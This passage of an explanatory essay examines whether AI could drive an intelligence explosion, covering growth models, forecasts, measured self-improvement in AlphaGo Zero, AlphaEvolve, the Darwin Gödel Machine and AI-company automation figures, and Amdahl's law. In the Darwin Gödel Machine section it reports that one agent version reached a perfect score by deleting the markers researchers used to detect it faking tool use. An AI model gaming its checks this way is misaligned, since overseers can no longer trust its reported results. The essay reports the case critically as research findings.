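The paper's most relevant distinction for general intelligence is between narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for software progress to accelerate. Software could therefore improve faster and faster while AI got no better at nursing or running a company. For broad capability to accelerate too, the gains would have to keep carrying over to other fields, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that a lack of data in those fields could prevent this.

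They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Besides AI research, it would probably cover tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics. An advance in a narrow field could also turn out to be general. For example, a system used to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

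A feedback loop in AI research can stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the second process's use to a hundredth, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further gains in the second process barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. As in Chollet's argument, the unimproved part becomes a bottleneck, so a broader system, one that can improve more parts of AI research, sustains the acceleration for longer.

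*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth equation in which better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, a large gain in research per chip does not make up for a failure to shrink that share. The share is about as close as these models come to a term for generality, and it covers only AI research tasks.

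### What forecasters ask about instead

Forecasters need checkable events, so they also replace general intelligence with a list of jobs or tests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the milestone of an "automated coder", meaning AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, used a similar milestone called a superhuman coder. According to Davidson and Houlden, the scenario's median forecast put eight months between that coder and a superintelligent AI researcher. In their own model, the probability of a shorter gap is roughly 20%.

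The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The first requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The second requires a harder Turing test with images and sound, high scores on exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Forecasters have usually expected the second system several years after the first. Some of that gap is irrelevant to an intelligence explosion, because a machine can design AI systems without being able to assemble a model car.

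The largest gap comes from a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers who estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those who estimated the same for every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

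An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The people asked about occupations had first been asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind. Both forecasts are now out of date. The 2047 date was already 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022, though that change was small compared with the effect of the wording.

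The same survey asked about the explosion argument directly, without using the word "intelligence". It described a future in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. Because "nearly all research and development" includes drug trials and materials science, the question assumes much broader abilities than the growth equation does. A researcher who expects AI software to improve explosively, but clinical trials to keep slowing medical progress, could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

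## Measured results of AI systems that improve AI systems

Growth models depend on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one. Researchers have measured this directly in a few systems that improved themselves, their successors or the software they run on. The gains were often large on the problem researchers chose to measure, but it is less clear whether they extended to other problems.

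### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, is still the clearest example of fast self-improvement on one fixed problem. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned from the rules alone, without human games. A neural network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to simulate 1,600 possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After each game against itself, the program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's results and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual outcome. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

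AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed after its first three days of training. Elo ratings measure strength in games, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating above 4,000 after three days, compared with about 3,700 for the best human player. DeepMind trained another version, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days, and it finished at 5,185. Even if this version had reached only 4,000 after three days, it gained just 30 or so points a day over the remaining 37.

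Those later points still mattered, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a gain of nearly 1,200 multiplies them by almost a thousand. How sharply progress slowed therefore depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for AI benchmarks. It is also unclear whether the game itself, the size of the network or the training method limited progress.

AlphaGo Zero adjusted its network's weights, but people made the improvements to the network's design and the way it learned. Silver and colleagues measured a gain of over 600 Elo points from using a newer type of network, and about 600 more from merging two networks into one.

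The training method also worked for other games. Silver, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) used it in a program called AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what the program learned from Go did not help it play chess.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge and many specialised components would matter more than a system's basic design. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design and ended up with a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not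 a general AI, but concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion in ability.

Hanson answered that the real dispute was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and powerful tool, like sorting algorithms, which also outperform people. Most problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no reason to think one more would change this.

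Hanson's reply seems right about breadth, because most problems lack Go's exact rules, definite winner and unlimited practice. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn it. He used AlphaGo Zero against Chollet to refute the claim that no single system can outdo what a whole civilisation has learned about a subject, and it does refute that claim. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding, but did not claim that they would.

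### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which applies a similar loop to computer programs. A language model generates changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up one component of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

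AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a case of AI speeding up the development of its successor, though it saved only 1% of the training time. A 23% speed-up shortens a component's running time by about 19%, so this component must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. If every later round also saved 1%, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution for about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. The method works on many problems, as long as a computer can score the answers. Each solution is still specific to its problem, so a better scheduling rule, for example, doesn't help with matrix multiplication.

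The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented the same month, is closer to Good's loop because it rewrites the program that does the rewriting. That program is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. The agent changes its own code, and the researchers' system then tests the new version on programming problems and archives working versions for later ones to build on. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agent had given itself better tools for editing files and had started to produce several solutions and choose between them.

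The gains also transferred. The improved agent still beat the original when the researchers replaced its language model with a different one, and improvements it found while working in Python helped with other programming languages. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and the results were worse. So becoming better at programming made the agent better at improving itself, which is the kind of gain a seed AI needs.

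But all of these tests involved programming, and the loop improved the tools around the language model without changing the model itself. A better file editor is unlikely to make an agent better at medicine. One version of the agent also got a perfect score without any real improvement. The researchers had asked the system to stop the agent from pretending to have used its tools, and this version removed the markers they used to detect the pretence.

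### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

AI companies have published figures about their own research that they defined and collected themselves. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

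The 52-fold figure measures the speed-up in the code, not in Anthropic's research. Anthropic cautions that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task. It shows very fast progress on a task that is about as close to Go as AI research gets, since the goal is fixed and success is measured by running time.

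In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production, so some of their advantage over the researchers was apparently specific to the original problem.

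Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

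### What "leads" and "research intern" mean

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work.

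Claude can lead a larger share of the work without making the existing work faster. Suppose researchers do 100 tasks a month and Claude starts to lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as before. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic consists of such extra tasks. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so it probably would not have been done without Claude.

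OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

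According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This would mean roughly four times as much research as people working alone only if an agent achieved as much in a day as a person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

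### Evidence of smaller gains

Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is much lower than these figures might suggest. In the March 2026 survey, its staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own productivity. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, although it called the research significantly faster. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, also reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace attributable to AI.

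Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below the survey's figure, and outside reviewers have also doubted this kind of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. But it also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

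*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much AI has automated research in practice. It proposes also tracking quantities such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

Another check is to have researchers judge finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's statement that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals.

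The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If he is right, models have been getting better at benchmarks without getting much better at the work that would drive an intelligence explosion. But flat results can also mean that the tasks are still slightly too hard for the models, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 were until scores suddenly rose.

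### How a 52-fold gain can add 11%

A very large gain on one task can produce only a small gain overall if the task is a small part of the process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and its parts happen one after another. For ten of those days, the researchers are waiting for code with as much room for improvement as the code in Anthropic's test.

| Part of the project | Days at first | Slow code runs 52 times faster | Writing code is also 4 times faster | Half as many main experiments |
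|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running slow code | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing code | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Running the main experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Choosing experiments and judging results | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total days** | **100** | **90.2** | **67.7** | **47.7** |
| **Overall speed** | **1** | **1.11** | **1.48** | **2.10** |

The 52-fold gain makes the project only 11% faster. A threefold gain on the same code would already have made it 7% faster, so a year of spectacular progress on the test is worth about four percentage points here. An infinite gain would add almost nothing more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

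1 / (1 − p + p / s)

times as fast. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on one component of Gemini's training shrank to 1% in the same way.

Even when researchers also write code four times as fast, the project is less than twice as fast. It becomes more than twice as fast only in the last column, where better choices halve the number of main experiments. That gain is much smaller than the others, but it applies to the largest part of the project. An AI system that was only twice as good at every part would also double the project's speed. Breadth across the tasks of AI research can therefore matter more than extraordinary skill at one of them, even if the system is useless at everything outside AI research.

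The imaginary project leaves out how people respond. When code takes less time to write, researchers write more of it, and someone has to check it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Yudkowsky allowed for a similar limit in his reply to Chollet, where he guessed that computer processors a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five. This is the limit Amdahl's law gives if a fifth of the work gets no faster.

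By the same formula, if AI made half of the research process 52 times as fast, the whole process would be slightly less than twice as fast, in line with what Anthropic reports. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the process by that much, the whole would be about 8.5 times as fast, and with 99%, about 34 times. If its AI learned to do most of the remaining tasks, a company could therefore go quickly from a barely noticeable speed-up to a very large one, even if the AI got no better at the tasks it could already do.
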